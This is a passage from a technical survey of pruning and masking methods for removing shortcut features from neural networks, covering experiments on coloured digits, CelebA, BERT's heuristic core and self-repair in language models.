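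This conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. MRM learned its mask on training data in which the top and bottom pictures always agreed. On that data, a mask that kept only a working detector for 7s and 9s would have had no advantage over one that kept only the detector for 0s and 1s, so the search could have missed a 7-and-9 detector even if the network contained one. An oracle mask, learned on dominoes with a random top picture, would have been a better test. The full network's accuracy does show that the bottom picture had almost no influence on its answers.

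The training images contained enough information to learn the intended rule. Pagliardini and colleagues showed this by training a second network to label the same images correctly while disagreeing with the first network on unlabelled images that combined the two cues in new ways. For instance, the first network classifies a pink 5 as a 1 because of its colour. The second network can disagree here and still fit all the training labels if it uses shape instead of colour. The better network of each pair reached 90.2% on the coloured digits, 94.8% on the coats and dresses, and 73.3% on the cars and trucks.

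These figures come from a favourable case, in which the unlabelled images came from the test distribution and the researchers chose between the two networks using labelled images in which the shortcut was random. When the unlabelled dominoes contained neither cars nor trucks, accuracy on cars and trucks fell to 58.0%. Even in the favourable case, the researchers obtained the intended rule by training a new network and removed nothing from the old one.

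### Why training can leave the intended feature unlearned

Pagliardini and colleagues attribute the failure to simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-based training to favor the simplest feature that predicts the label. This often helps, because simple rules are less likely to fit noise. But in extreme cases, a network relies only on the simplest feature, even if a more complex one predicts the label equally well or better. In the dominoes, a few pixels in the middle of the top picture are enough to distinguish a 0 from a 1, while telling a coat from a dress is harder.

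A related effect, gradient starvation, helps explain why the harder feature does not catch up later. Mohammad Pezeshki and others described it in 2021. Take a classifier with two classes and let *z* be the score in favour of the right answer, so that the network gives that answer a probability of 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). With the usual loss, each example pushes on the weights in proportion to

1 − 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>) = 1/(1 + e<sup>*z*</sup>)

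At the start of training, *z* is about 0 and the push is 0.5. Once the shortcut has raised *z* to 5, the push falls to about 0.007. The weights that could detect coats and dresses get the same weakened push, although they have contributed nothing so far. Simplicity bias leads the model to learn the shortcut first, and learning it removes most of the push to learn anything else.

Conflicting examples, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, restore the pressure to learn the intended feature. If the shortcut gives such an example a score of −5, the loss gradient with respect to that score has magnitude 0.993, about 150 times that of an ordinary example. This is one reason conflicting examples can determine whether a network learns the intended feature at all, even when they make up only a fraction of a percent of the training data. A large network may memorize them instead.

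A network that relies on a shortcut may therefore have learned the intended feature but given it too little influence, as in the first coloured-digit experiments. It may also have barely learned the feature, as the chance-level scores on the dominoes suggest. Removing the shortcut is suitable only in the first case, and accuracy on conflicting examples can help tell the two apart.

### Finding a solution or creating one

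Even if an oracle mask turns a colour-based network into a good digit classifier, this does not prove that the network already contained one, because learning a mask is itself a form of training. The search adjusts one number per weight to reduce the loss on labelled examples. It differs from ordinary training only in that each weight must end up either unchanged or at zero.

That restriction is weaker than it looks. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* describes proofs of a "strong" version of the hypothesis, in which the weights are random and untrained. For any target network with bounded weights, a large enough random network contains a subnetwork with roughly the same accuracy. In one result, the random network needs only a logarithmic factor more neurons for each weight of the target. Some mask would therefore make a large enough random network recognize digits, even though the network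 has learned nothing about them. So the existence of a good mask does not, on its own, show that training put the solution there.

The risk that a mask stores answers or assembles a new mechanism, rather than revealing an existing one, depends on how finely it divides the network. A mask over a million weights involves a million yes-or-no choices, while the labels of 10,000 images in ten classes contain only about 33,000 bits of information, so in principle the mask has ample room to do either. A mask over the 144 attention heads of BERT's base version involves only 144 choices, so its success would be harder to explain unless the network already contained useful heads.

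Csordás and colleagues tested whether a network uses the subnetwork that a mask finds, not just whether that subnetwork exists. They trained networks to add two pairs of numbers, learned a mask for the first sum, and inverted it, deleting the weights the mask had kept. In an ordinary feedforward network, accuracy on the first sum fell from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on the second stayed at 94%. In a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, the figures were 2% and 100%. The original networks must have been using the weights that the mask identified. However, these networks could already do both sums, and Csordás and colleagues caution that inversion works only when the two functions use entirely separate weights.

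The same check would be useful for the coloured digits. If the biased network's 62.2% accuracy depends on the subnetwork that an oracle mask picks out, deleting that subnetwork should remove most of that accuracy. On the dominoes, the network has almost no accuracy to lose, so deleting the subnetwork could not show whether the network had an unused solution.

Another control is to learn a mask on the same architecture with its initial random weights, using the same images and the same penalty. If this mask did as well as the one from the shortcut network, the solution could not be credited to training on the biased data. If it did worse, the result would still be ambiguous, because a network that has learned about colour may also have general-purpose edge and curve detectors that a mask could combine into a digit classifier. A stricter control is a network trained only to name colours, on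 digits whose shapes are unrelated to the label. Its training would use similar images but would not reward telling digits apart. If masks recovered digit classification much better from the shortcut network than from this one, that would be good evidence that the shortcut network had learned part of the intended rule.

A further control would assign arbitrary labels to the images and learn a mask for those labels. Any success with that mask would measure how much the search can build by itself. All of these masks would need to keep the same number of weights and be tested on images not used in the search.

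More recent work has not settled how far networks divide into parts with distinct functions. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026), which extends the search for subnetworks to agents trained on several tasks, describes the earlier evidence as mixed.

For a developer who only wants a working classifier, it may not matter whether the mask found the intended solution in the network or created it. But creating the solution requires informative examples, so masking should be compared with simpler ways of using them, such as retraining only the network's last layer.

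## How can the shortcut be found without data from the new conditions?

A developer who wants to repair a model before conditions change lacks the data needed to find an oracle mask. Most methods instead try to tell the shortcut from the intended rule using the few training examples where the two disagree.

Suppose a network has learned two features. The intended feature gives the right label 90% of the time, in training and afterwards. The shortcut gives the right label 99% of the time in training but only 50% after the shift. In a training set of 1,000 images, the shortcut is right on 990 and wrong on 10, which are the conflicting examples. Assume that the intended feature is right on 90% of each group. A mask that keeps just one feature then scores as follows:

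| Feature kept | Training accuracy | Accuracy with both groups weighted equally | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 99% | 50% | 50% |
| Intended feature | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Pruning that preserves training accuracy keeps the shortcut. Giving the ordinary and conflicting images equal total weight ranks the intended circuit above the shortcut, because the shortcut gets every ordinary image right and every conflicting image wrong. Each conflicting image then counts 99 times as much as an ordinary one, though any weight above 11 would be enough here.

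This requires no data from the new conditions, but it requires knowing which ten images conflict, and ten images are very little evidence for choosing a mask.

### Why ordinary pruning keeps the shortcut

Park and colleagues analysed the problem in a linear classifier. The label *y* is 1 or −1, and one input, the intended feature, always equals *y*. The other *D* inputs are shortcuts. In training, each shortcut equals *y* with probability *p*, independently of the others. After the shift, that probability is 1/2.

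Training gives the intended feature a weight *w*<sub>0</sub> and shortcut *i* a weight *w*<sub>*i*</sub>. A random mask then keeps the intended feature with probability *π*<sub>0</sub> and shortcut *i* with probability *π*<sub>*i*</sub>. The ratio *α*<sub>*i*</sub> = *w*<sub>*i*</sub>/*w*<sub>0</sub> measures how heavily the classifier relies on shortcut *i*. Park and colleagues proved these two limits:

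training error ≤ 2 exp(−2[*π*<sub>0</sub> + (2*p* − 1) Σ*α*<sub>*i*</sub>*π*<sub>*i*</sub>]² / [1 + 4Σ*α*<sub>*i*</sub>²])

error after the shift ≤ 2 exp(−2*π*<sub>0</sub>² / [1 + 4Σ*α*<sub>*i*</sub>²])

The bounds come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often a sum of independent terms can fall far below its average. For an example with *y* = 1, the classifier adds up the weighted inputs that the mask keeps and makes an error if the sum is negative. The intended feature contributes *w*<sub>0</sub>*π*<sub>0</sub> on average. Shortcut *i* is 1 with probability *p* and −1 otherwise, so its average value is 2*p* − 1 and its average contribution is (2*p* − 1)*w*<sub>*i*</sub>*π*<sub>*i*</sub>. The denominators in the bounds reflect how widely the terms can vary. After the shift, *p* is 1/2, so the shortcuts contribute nothing on average and their term appears only in the training bound.

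For example, suppose there are ten shortcuts with *α*<sub>*i*</sub> = 0.5 and *p* = 0.95. A mask that keeps everything has a training bound of about 0.008. Deleting each shortcut with probability one half raises the training bound to 0.29 and leaves the other bound unchanged. A search guided by training error would therefore tend to keep the shortcuts.

The bounds are upper limits, so a gap between them doesn't prove a gap between the errors. They are also loose: a classifier with no shortcut weights would never make an error, yet the second bound can't fall below 0.27 even then. That bound also doesn't improve when the mask deletes shortcuts, because the denominator includes their weights either way. The analysis gives a reason why pruning on biased data would keep the shortcut, but it doesn't show how much deleting the shortcut would help.

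A trained classifier can still rely on shortcuts when a perfect feature is available. With unlimited data and training time, the ratio *α*<sub>*i*</sub> goes to zero, because *w*<sub>0</sub> keeps growing while *w*<sub>*i*</sub> levels off at ½ ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). But *w*<sub>0</sub> grows only logarithmically, and when *p* is close to 1 the ratio falls very slowly. Park and colleagues simulated this with 15 shortcuts and found that the average ratio rose towards 1 as *p* approached 0.99, which means the classifier relied on each shortcut almost as much as on the intended feature.

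Adding conflicting examples closes the gap between the bounds. Setting a share *φ* of each shortcut's values to −*y* changes the factor 2*p* − 1 in the training bound to 2*p*(1 − *φ*) − 1. The new factor is zero, and the two bounds are identical, when *φ* = 1 − 1/(2*p*), or about 0.47 for *p* = 0.95. The shortcuts then no longer help reduce the training bound, just as the shortcut in the 1,000 images lost its advantage when both groups had equal weight.

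### Contrastive weight pruning

In practice nobody may have marked the conflicting examples. Park and colleagues' method, contrastive weight pruning, guesses which ones they are:

1. **Find likely conflicts.** Train a separate, deliberately biased network with the loss (1 − *P*<sup>*q*</sup>)/*q*, where *P* is the probability it gives to the right answer and *q* is 0.7. Compared with the usual loss, this multiplies each example's gradient by *P*<sup>*q*</sup>, which is 0.93 when *P* is 0.9 but only 0.20 when *P* is 0.1. Easy examples dominate, so the network should learn the shortcut. The training examples it gets wrong are the likely conflicts.
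2. **Learn the mask.** Train the main network normally and freeze its weights. Then search for a sparse mask, counting the likely conflicts 80 times as heavily as other examples. A contrastive term in the loss also favours masks that give conflicting and ordinary examples of the same class similar internal representations.
3. **Fine-tune.** Continue training the surviving weights, again with extra weight on the likely conflicts.

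On coloured digits with 0.5% conflicting examples (249 of 55,000 images), this averaged 93.4% accuracy over four seeds, compared with 62.4% for standard training and 61.0% for Modular Risk Minimization.

The guesses don't have to be very accurate. Park and colleagues also used a version of CIFAR-10 in which each class usually has its own kind of image corruption, such as frost or blur. When 1% of examples conflicted with this pattern, 86% of the images they flagged were real conflicts, and accuracy rose from 28.0% to 41.6%. When they instead flagged the images that an ordinary network got wrong after its training was stopped early, only 20% were real conflicts, but accuracy still reached 36.2%.

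To find out which parts of the method matter, they switched them on and off on coloured digits with 1% conflicting examples:

| Pruning | Contrastive term | Reweighting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 43.1% |
| Yes | No | In the mask search only | 50.3% |
| No | No | Yes | 73.2% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 79.3% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 84.8% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 88.0% |

The baseline of 43.1% is low because Park and colleagues used a weaker optimizer in this experiment to bring out the differences. In their main experiment, standard training scored 81.7% on the same task.

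Reweighting alone adds 30.1 points, and pruning adds another 11.6. The network in the second row, at 50.3%, was fine-tuned without reweighting, but the search for its mask used reweighting, so its result still depends on information about conflicts. All the pruned networks were fine-tuned, so the table doesn't show the effect of removal alone. They also had an extra stage of optimization, the mask search, which may account for some of the 11.6 points.

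Pruning made a similar difference on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The task is to recognize blond hair, and gender is the shortcut because few of the blond people are men. Worst-group accuracy was 47.0% with standard training, 67.9% with the rest of the method but no pruning, and 79.3% with pruning. Average accuracy fell slightly, from 95.9% without pruning to 94.5% with it.

### Using clusters instead of mistakes

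A network that fits its training data almost perfectly makes too few mistakes to reveal the conflicts. Developers can train another network or go back to an earlier checkpoint, but then they have to choose a stopping point. In *Out of Spuriousity*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) avoid this by looking at how the finished network groups its training images. Their method, PRUSC, doesn't need labels for the shortcut or a record of training.

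PRUSC relies on the observation that images with the same shortcut often have similar activations in the network's last hidden layer. Le and colleagues used these activations to divide the CelebA training images into eight clusters, in a network trained only to predict hair colour. Labelling each cluster with its most common gender gives the correct gender for 97.3% of the images.

If at least 90% of a cluster belongs to one class, PRUSC treats the remaining images in it as likely conflicts, such as a blond man in a cluster of dark-haired men. PRUSC puts these images into a small training set with equal numbers from each class, and fills the rest of the set evenly from the suitable clusters. The mask search then uses a contrastive loss that pulls together images of the same class from different clusters and pushes apart images within a cluster. After the search, PRUSC fine-tunes the surviving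 weights on the small set for a few epochs.

Le and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy over five runs on CelebA, Waterbirds and ISIC, a collection of skin photographs for detecting cancer. Nearly half of the benign ISIC images show coloured patches on the skin, but none of the malignant ones do. The researchers added patches to malignant images to test this missing combination.

| Dataset | Standard training | Contrastive weight pruning | PRUSC | Last-layer retraining with group labels |
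|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 49.7% | 73.2% | 89.7% | 88.3% |
| ISIC | 34.4% | 45.1% | 75.1% | 77.7% |
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 66.4% | 82.5% | 91.5% |

PRUSC performed nearly as well as the method that uses group labels on two of the datasets, and on ISIC it did so without training on any malignant images with a patch. Contrastive weight pruning did worse than standard training on Waterbirds, though that result comes from a rival group's re-run of the method.

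Part of PRUSC's success comes from the small training set. On CelebA, fine-tuning the whole network on this set without pruning gave 78.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 89.6% for the full method. Applying the mask without fine-tuning gave 43.7%, no better than before the repair. Pruning without the contrastive loss and then fine-tuning gave 41.8%, far below fine-tuning alone, probably because the search without this loss had deleted features that fine-tuning could have used.

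The clusters may not always correspond to the shortcut. With fewer than eight clusters, the CelebA results were unstable and generally worse. Worst-group accuracy was best when PRUSC removed 40% to 50% of the weights, but average accuracy hardly changed until it had removed about 70%, so a developer without group labels could not have used average accuracy to choose how much to prune.

### Masks that work without fine-tuning

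Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing surgeon*, looked for subnetworks that work with their original trained weights. They attached a small classifier to the network's last hidden layer and trained it to predict the shortcut, such as the colour of a digit. They then searched for a mask that would keep the main task accurate while leaving this classifier as little information as possible.

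*Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) developed this into a method called BISE. The paper reports that the earlier version relied on an unbiased training set, and that it reduced accuracy from 88.9% to 80.6% when given biased coloured digits. BISE works with the biased set but needs a label for the shortcut in every image. It uses these labels to give each combination of digit and colour the same total weight. With ten digits, ten colours and 1% conflicting examples, each conflicting image counts 891 times as much as an ordinary one.

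The masks switch off whole filters, the units that detect patterns in an image. The digit network has 531,210 weights but only 240 mask entries, which leaves little room for the mask to build a digit classifier of its own. Without any change to the weights, BISE improved accuracy as follows:

| Conflicting examples in training | Standard training | BISE |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88.9% | 96.1% |
| 0.5% | 75.1% | 92.2% |
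| 0.3% | 66.1% | 90.8% |
| 0.1% | 10.0% | 15.7% |

In the last row, the original network was at chance, and Nahon and colleagues' method reached only 19.9%, even with unbiased data. The network had probably not learned enough about the digits' shapes for any mask to recover them. The oracle test used on the dominoes could have checked this. Fine-tuning the pruned network on the reweighted training set raised accuracy to 60.5%, so the rare conflicting images contained useful information that the original training had not used.

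As with contrastive weight pruning, much of the improvement came from reweighting. With 1% conflicting examples, a mask learned with neither reweighting nor the penalty on colour information reached 91.9% accuracy. Reweighting alone raised this to 96.0%, while the penalty alone gave 91.1%. A new classifier could still read the colour from the last hidden layer of the network pruned by BISE 82.1% of the time, down from 97.6%, so BISE did not erase the shortcut.

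When shortcut labels aren't available, BISE can use the predictions of a second network trained for a single epoch. Such a network has usually learned little besides the shortcut, so if it predicts "3" for an image of a 7, the image probably has the usual colour of a 3. On CelebA, this gave 87.5% accuracy, compared with 89.7% with true labels and 76.5% for standard training. BISE worked less well with two shortcuts at once. On digits with a different colour on each side, it raised accuracy from 5.2% to only 7.7% on images where both colours were misleading, even with labels for both shortcuts.

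### Other signs of a shortcut

Unusually low loss on a training example can be a sign that the model is solving it by the shortcut. Feature-targeted pruning, the method in *Exploring Optimal Substructure for Out-of-distribution Generalization via Feature-targeted Model Pruning*, looks for these examples during training and penalizes the features that are active on them. To set the threshold for "low", the developer has to supply the shares of ordinary and conflicting examples in the training set. The method raised accuracy from 62.2% to 84.3% on coloured digits, but only from 27.4% to 28.4% on objects against real scenes. An object that stands out clearly can also produce a low loss, and the method would then penalize features it should keep.

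Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, look for neurons that are more active when the model is wrong. For each class, they subtract a neuron's median activation on correctly classified examples from its median on misclassified ones. For example, a neuron that responds to land might have a median of 2.0 on misclassified waterbirds and 0.3 on correctly classified ones. Because the difference of 1.7 is positive, the method sets the neuron's output to zero and retrains the last layer. In their linear analysis, this brings the weight on the intended feature closer to its ideal value but does not reduce the weight on the shortcut, so better accuracy may not mean the shortcut has gone.

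*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) also works without shortcut labels and on a frozen model. It identifies directions in the model's representations that correspond to shortcuts for particular classes, so that someone can intervene on them later.

### Where the missing information comes from

Methods that train without shortcut labels can still use them in the validation data, the examples used to compare versions of a model and choose settings. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) points out that many such methods need group labels there to specify which biases to address. The composition of the validation data matters even without labels. In Waterbirds' validation set, each kind of bird appears equally often over land and water. Le and colleagues retrained a network's last layer on training images with equal numbers of each class and got a worst-group accuracy of 75.5%. They cite 92.6% from LaBonte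 and others, who drew the images from the validation set instead.

BISE also benefits from using a validation set to choose the mask. On CivilComments, a set of online comments for detecting toxic language, the last mask that the search produced had a worst-group accuracy of 67.9%, while the best mask chosen with a validation set reached 80.4%. Some of the improvement that seems to come from a better search can therefore come from the data used to choose the mask.

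Methods that work without this help have to assume something about the shortcut. Contrastive weight pruning uses a biased network to find images that conflict with the shortcut, which works only if the shortcut is easier to learn than the intended rule. If the intended rule is easier, the network learns that instead, and the images it gets wrong are unusual or wrongly labelled ones. PRUSC assumes that the shortcut shapes the clusters, and feature-targeted pruning assumes that it makes examples easy. These assumptions are reasonable for coloured digits, but a developer facing an unknown shortcut can't confirm them from training accuracy.

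The 1,000 images show why some such assumption is unavoidable. Suppose the ten images on which the 99% feature fails are mislabelled. That feature is then the intended one, and weighting the two groups equally would replace it with a rule that is right only 90% of the time. The images, labels and network are the same whether or not the ten labels are wrong, so no calculation on them alone can determine which feature to remove. Someone who knows the task could often decide by looking at the ten images.

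## Can the shortcut be cut out without damaging the intended mechanism?

A developer who has correctly identified a shortcut may still be unable to remove it cleanly. The intended mechanism may take some of its input from the shortcut's components, or other components may compensate for the removed ones and preserve the shortcut's effect. The best evidence of the first problem comes from Bhaskar and colleagues, who looked for competing subnetworks in BERT and found that the subnetworks overlapped.

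### Word overlap in BERT

They trained BERT on natural language inference. In this task, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. On the training dataset, MNLI, a model can do well by answering "entails" whenever the sentences share many words. HANS, a test set that McCoy and others published in 2019, contains pairs for which this shortcut fails. Bhaskar and colleagues concentrated on the four kinds of pair that BERT handled best, with 1,000 examples of each:

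| Kind of pair | First sentence | Second sentence | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The doctor advised the president. | The president advised the doctor. | 86.7% |
| Preposition | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 73.5% |
| "If" clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The actor ran. | 33.0% |
| Verb clause | The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted. | The tourists shouted. | 33.4% |

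In the HANS examples tested, the second sentence never follows from the first, so a model that used only word overlap would score close to zero. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off at about 83% early in training, but its accuracy on HANS rose much later, which looked like grokking.

To find subnetworks, the researchers froze the trained weights and searched for masks that keep or remove whole attention heads and feed-forward layers. They chose a subnetwork size and optimized each mask to reproduce the full model's predictions rather than the correct labels.

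They ran the search 12 times on the same model with different seeds, removing half of the components each time. All 12 subnetworks scored within three points of the full model on MNLI, but their accuracy on "if" clauses ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%, compared with 33.0% for the full model. The subnetwork that got 50.2% on "if" clauses got only 19.5% on subject-object swaps. Another got 41.4% on swaps and 18.0% on "if" clauses. When they removed 70% of the components, the subnetworks still scored 74–76% on MNLI but failed almost completely on HANS.

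### The heuristic core

Nine heads appeared in every BERT subnetwork, including both those that did badly on HANS and those that did better. Twelve random selections of 30% of BERT's 144 heads would share fewer than 0.0001 heads on average. The same nine also remained after pruning a checkpoint from just before the model began to generalize. This overlap suggests that BERT does not have one subnetwork for the shortcut and another for the intended rule, since the subnetworks that did badly should then have had different heads from those that did better.

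Bhaskar and colleagues call these nine heads the heuristic core. Four of them attend to words that appear in both sentences. Others attend to the previous or next word or, in the higher layers, to the marker that separates the sentences.

As BERT generalized, its effective size (the size of the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy is within three points of the full model's) rose steeply for HANS and stayed about the same for MNLI. The rise also differs from grokking, where effective size falls because a sparse mechanism displaces a dense one. BERT seems to have learned simple features first and then added heads that use them.

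Removing heads from the full model supported this explanation. The table gives accuracy in per cent after removing the heads listed:

| Heads removed | MNLI | Swap | Preposition | "If" clause | Verb clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4 | 70.3 | 58.6 | 28.5 | 23.6 |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5 | 68.6 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 23.0 |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
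| All three of these | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 4.7 |
| Layer 8, head 11 | 81.0 | 88.3 | 76.5 | 37.6 | 34.1 |
| Layer 9, head 9 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 74.2 | 36.1 | 32.4 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 41.1 | 38.7 |

Removing one head in layer 4 cut accuracy on swaps from 86.7% to 45.4%, whereas removing a head outside the core lowered it by only half a point on average. Removing three core heads reduced accuracy on swaps to 3.6% but MNLI accuracy only from 83.3% to 80.4%, so a developer who checked only MNLI would have thought the removal did little harm.

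On swaps, removing the three heads together did more damage (83.1 points) than the sum of their separate effects (75.8 points). The same was true of the preposition pairs, but not of the two kinds of clause. This makes sense if the later heads compare words that the core heads have matched. To detect that the doctor and the president have changed places, a model has to connect each noun with its copy in the other sentence. Bhaskar and colleagues didn't trace this comparison step by step, but they concluded that removing the heuristic heads cannot make the model more robust.

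The last three rows complicate that conclusion, because removing some core heads helped. Without head 11 in layer 8, the model did better on all four kinds of pair but lost 2.3 points on MNLI. Removing head 10 in layer 10 improved accuracy on "if" clauses by 8.1 points but lowered it slightly on swaps. The gains are small, and Bhaskar and colleagues did not report the effect of removing these three heads together. Still, they suggest that a shortcut's later components may be safer to remove than its early ones.

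Results on two other models were broadly similar. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the most harmful single removal lowered accuracy on swaps from 99.4% to 89.8%. In GPT-2, removing one shared head raised accuracy on "if" clauses from 47.4% to 57.6%, while removing another lowered it to 34.5%. All these models are small by current standards, and Bhaskar and colleagues caution that models with 7 billion parameters or more may learn to generalize differently.

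### When memorization depends on the rule

The dependence can also run in the other direction. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on four-digit addition with 5% of the training answers wrong. Early in training, the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabelled sums, even though it had never seen their correct answers. It memorized the wrong answers only later.

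The model kept computing the correct answers after that. When the researchers converted its activations after layer 2 directly into predictions, they got the correct first digit for about half of the mislabelled sums and the memorized digit for about a tenth. After the next layer, nearly every prediction was the memorized digit.

A second task showed that memorization used the rule. The model answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which requires working out that Adam's mentor is Drew and then recalling whom Drew has a crush on. When Du and colleagues erased the information about the middle person from the activations, the model became worse at recalling wrong answers it had memorized, even though recalling them doesn't require identifying Drew. The decline was smaller than on questions the model had to work out. The circuit for working out answers was often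 a subset of the circuit for recalling memorized ones.

BERT's intended mechanism depends on the shortcut's word-matching heads, so removing those heads damages it. In Du and colleagues' models, the memorized answers depend on the rule, so someone could in principle remove only the parts added for memorization and keep the rule. Removing the whole memorization circuit would destroy the rule along with the memorized answers.

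A mask may not be able to remove even the added part. In the addition model, one neuron's activation on 3536 + 4028 fell from 2.07 before memorization to 0.18 afterwards, which helped the model give its memorized wrong answer. The neuron's activations on other sums stayed much the same, so switching it off would also affect sums it helped to get right. Du and colleagues instead replaced the activations in the feed-forward layers with those from an earlier checkpoint. This sharply reduced memorization and gave 100% accuracy on unseen sums, but it required a checkpoint that could already add correctly.

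The models in these experiments memorized random errors. Memorizing such errors usually does little harm on new examples, and Du and colleagues distinguish it from learning a shortcut, which can cause large losses after a distribution shift. Their results show that an unwanted mechanism can be built on a wanted one, but they don't show that shortcuts are usually built this way.

### A shortcut in the later layers

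Some larger language models have a shortcut that is easier to remove. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models often preferred an answer associated with the negated word, such as "frog". Llama preferred the right answer to the wrong one on only 50.5% of the negated prompts, where guessing would give 50%.

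But adding "not" shifted the scores towards the right answer at least 95% of the time in every model, so the models were processing the negation even when this didn't change their final answer. Zhou and colleagues then disabled attention in the later layers by letting each head attend only to the first token and the current one. Accuracy on negated prompts rose to 67.8% in Llama, from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral, and by between 8 and 16 points in the other four models.

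These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best starting layer for each model. About a third of the answers remained wrong. Still, the same intervention helped all six models, and it worked best when it started in the second half of the network. By then, the earlier layers had already processed much of the meaning of "not", so the intended mechanism depended less on the disabled heads.

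*Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) reports a similar contrast on two multi-step reasoning tasks. Switching off a single head that contributed to errors could correct wrong predictions without changing correct ones. Switching off heads that did more basic processing made the correct answer less likely.

### Self-repair

A shortcut can also survive the removal of its components if other parts of the network compensate, an effect called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) removed individual layers from a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements. When an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these two changes restored about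 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout did not cause the compensation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads. A head's direct effect is the amount it adds to the score of the correct next word, leaving aside its influence on later components. They define

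self-repair = change in the word's score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

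Part of this self-repair comes from how a transformer scales its activations. It divides them by their overall size before producing its output. Removing a head tends to reduce that size, so the remaining components have more effect on the output. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this rescaling. Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3.

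The best-studied example is a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while eight backup heads increased their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this circuit to two heads that normally oppose the name movers.

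A backup that does nothing until another component fails is hard to find in advance. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can be identical for such a backup and an irrelevant component. They therefore ablate each remaining head twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and rank the heads by the increase in their effect. This ranking identified the known backups much better than measurements on the intact model did. It also agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but only weakly, with an average rank correlation of about 0.12.

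Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent compensation is not a reaction to damage at all. They studied four language models judging statements true or false, and varied the signal from the one or two neurons that mattered most. The contribution of a later component *r* followed a straight line:

*E*<sub>*r*</sub>(*λ*) = own<sub>*r*</sub> + *γ*<sub>*r*</sub>*λ*

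Here *λ* is the strength of the signal, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is absent and −1 when the signal takes its value from the opposite kind of statement. The term own<sub>*r*</sub> is what the component contributes without the signal. If *γ*<sub>*r*</sub> is negative, the component is a counterweight, meaning that it opposes the signal in the intact model and opposes it less as the signal weakens. Of the 81 components tested, 68 fitted this relationship, and 52 of those were counterweights. In the name-mover circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also fitted it, and all seven were counterweights. The evidence covers only two tasks, so it does not rule out other kinds of backup elsewhere.

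The same analysis shows why the ablation method matters. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 when a picture contains grass and 1 when it doesn't. Setting it to 2, the midpoint, removes the information about grass. Setting it to 0 gives *λ* = −2 for a picture with grass, a stronger "no grass" signal than any real picture produces. The later layers may respond to this unnatural input in ways that are poor evidence of how the model would work without the shortcut.

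Most of the components in these experiments were useful, so the results don't show how often a shortcut would recover. Self-repair may also be weaker for basic operations. Rushing and Nanda noticed that heads that attend to the previous word or continue a repeated pattern did not seem to be repaired. Some of BERT's core heads do similarly basic work, which may be why removing them was so damaging.

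### A test to run before cutting

Before pruning anything, a developer can ablate the same components temporarily and measure the effect on both mechanisms. This requires pairs of examples that differ only in the shortcut, such as the same waterbird pasted over water and over land. Let *M* be the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one. If the intended mechanism contributes *u* to both versions, and the shortcut adds *v* to the ordinary version and subtracts it from the conflicting one, then

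*M*<sub>ordinary</sub> = *u* + *v* and *M*<sub>conflicting</sub> = *u* − *v*

Solving for the two contributions gives

*u* = (*M*<sub>ordinary</sub> + *M*<sub>conflicting</sub>)/2 and *v* = (*M*<sub>ordinary</sub> − *M*<sub>conflicting</sub>)/2

The developer calculates *u* and *v* before and after the ablation. With invented numbers, the main possibilities look like this:

| Situation | *M*<sub>ordinary</sub> | *M*<sub>conflicting</sub> | *u* | *v* |
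|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 5.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| The shortcut is gone and the intended mechanism is intact | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
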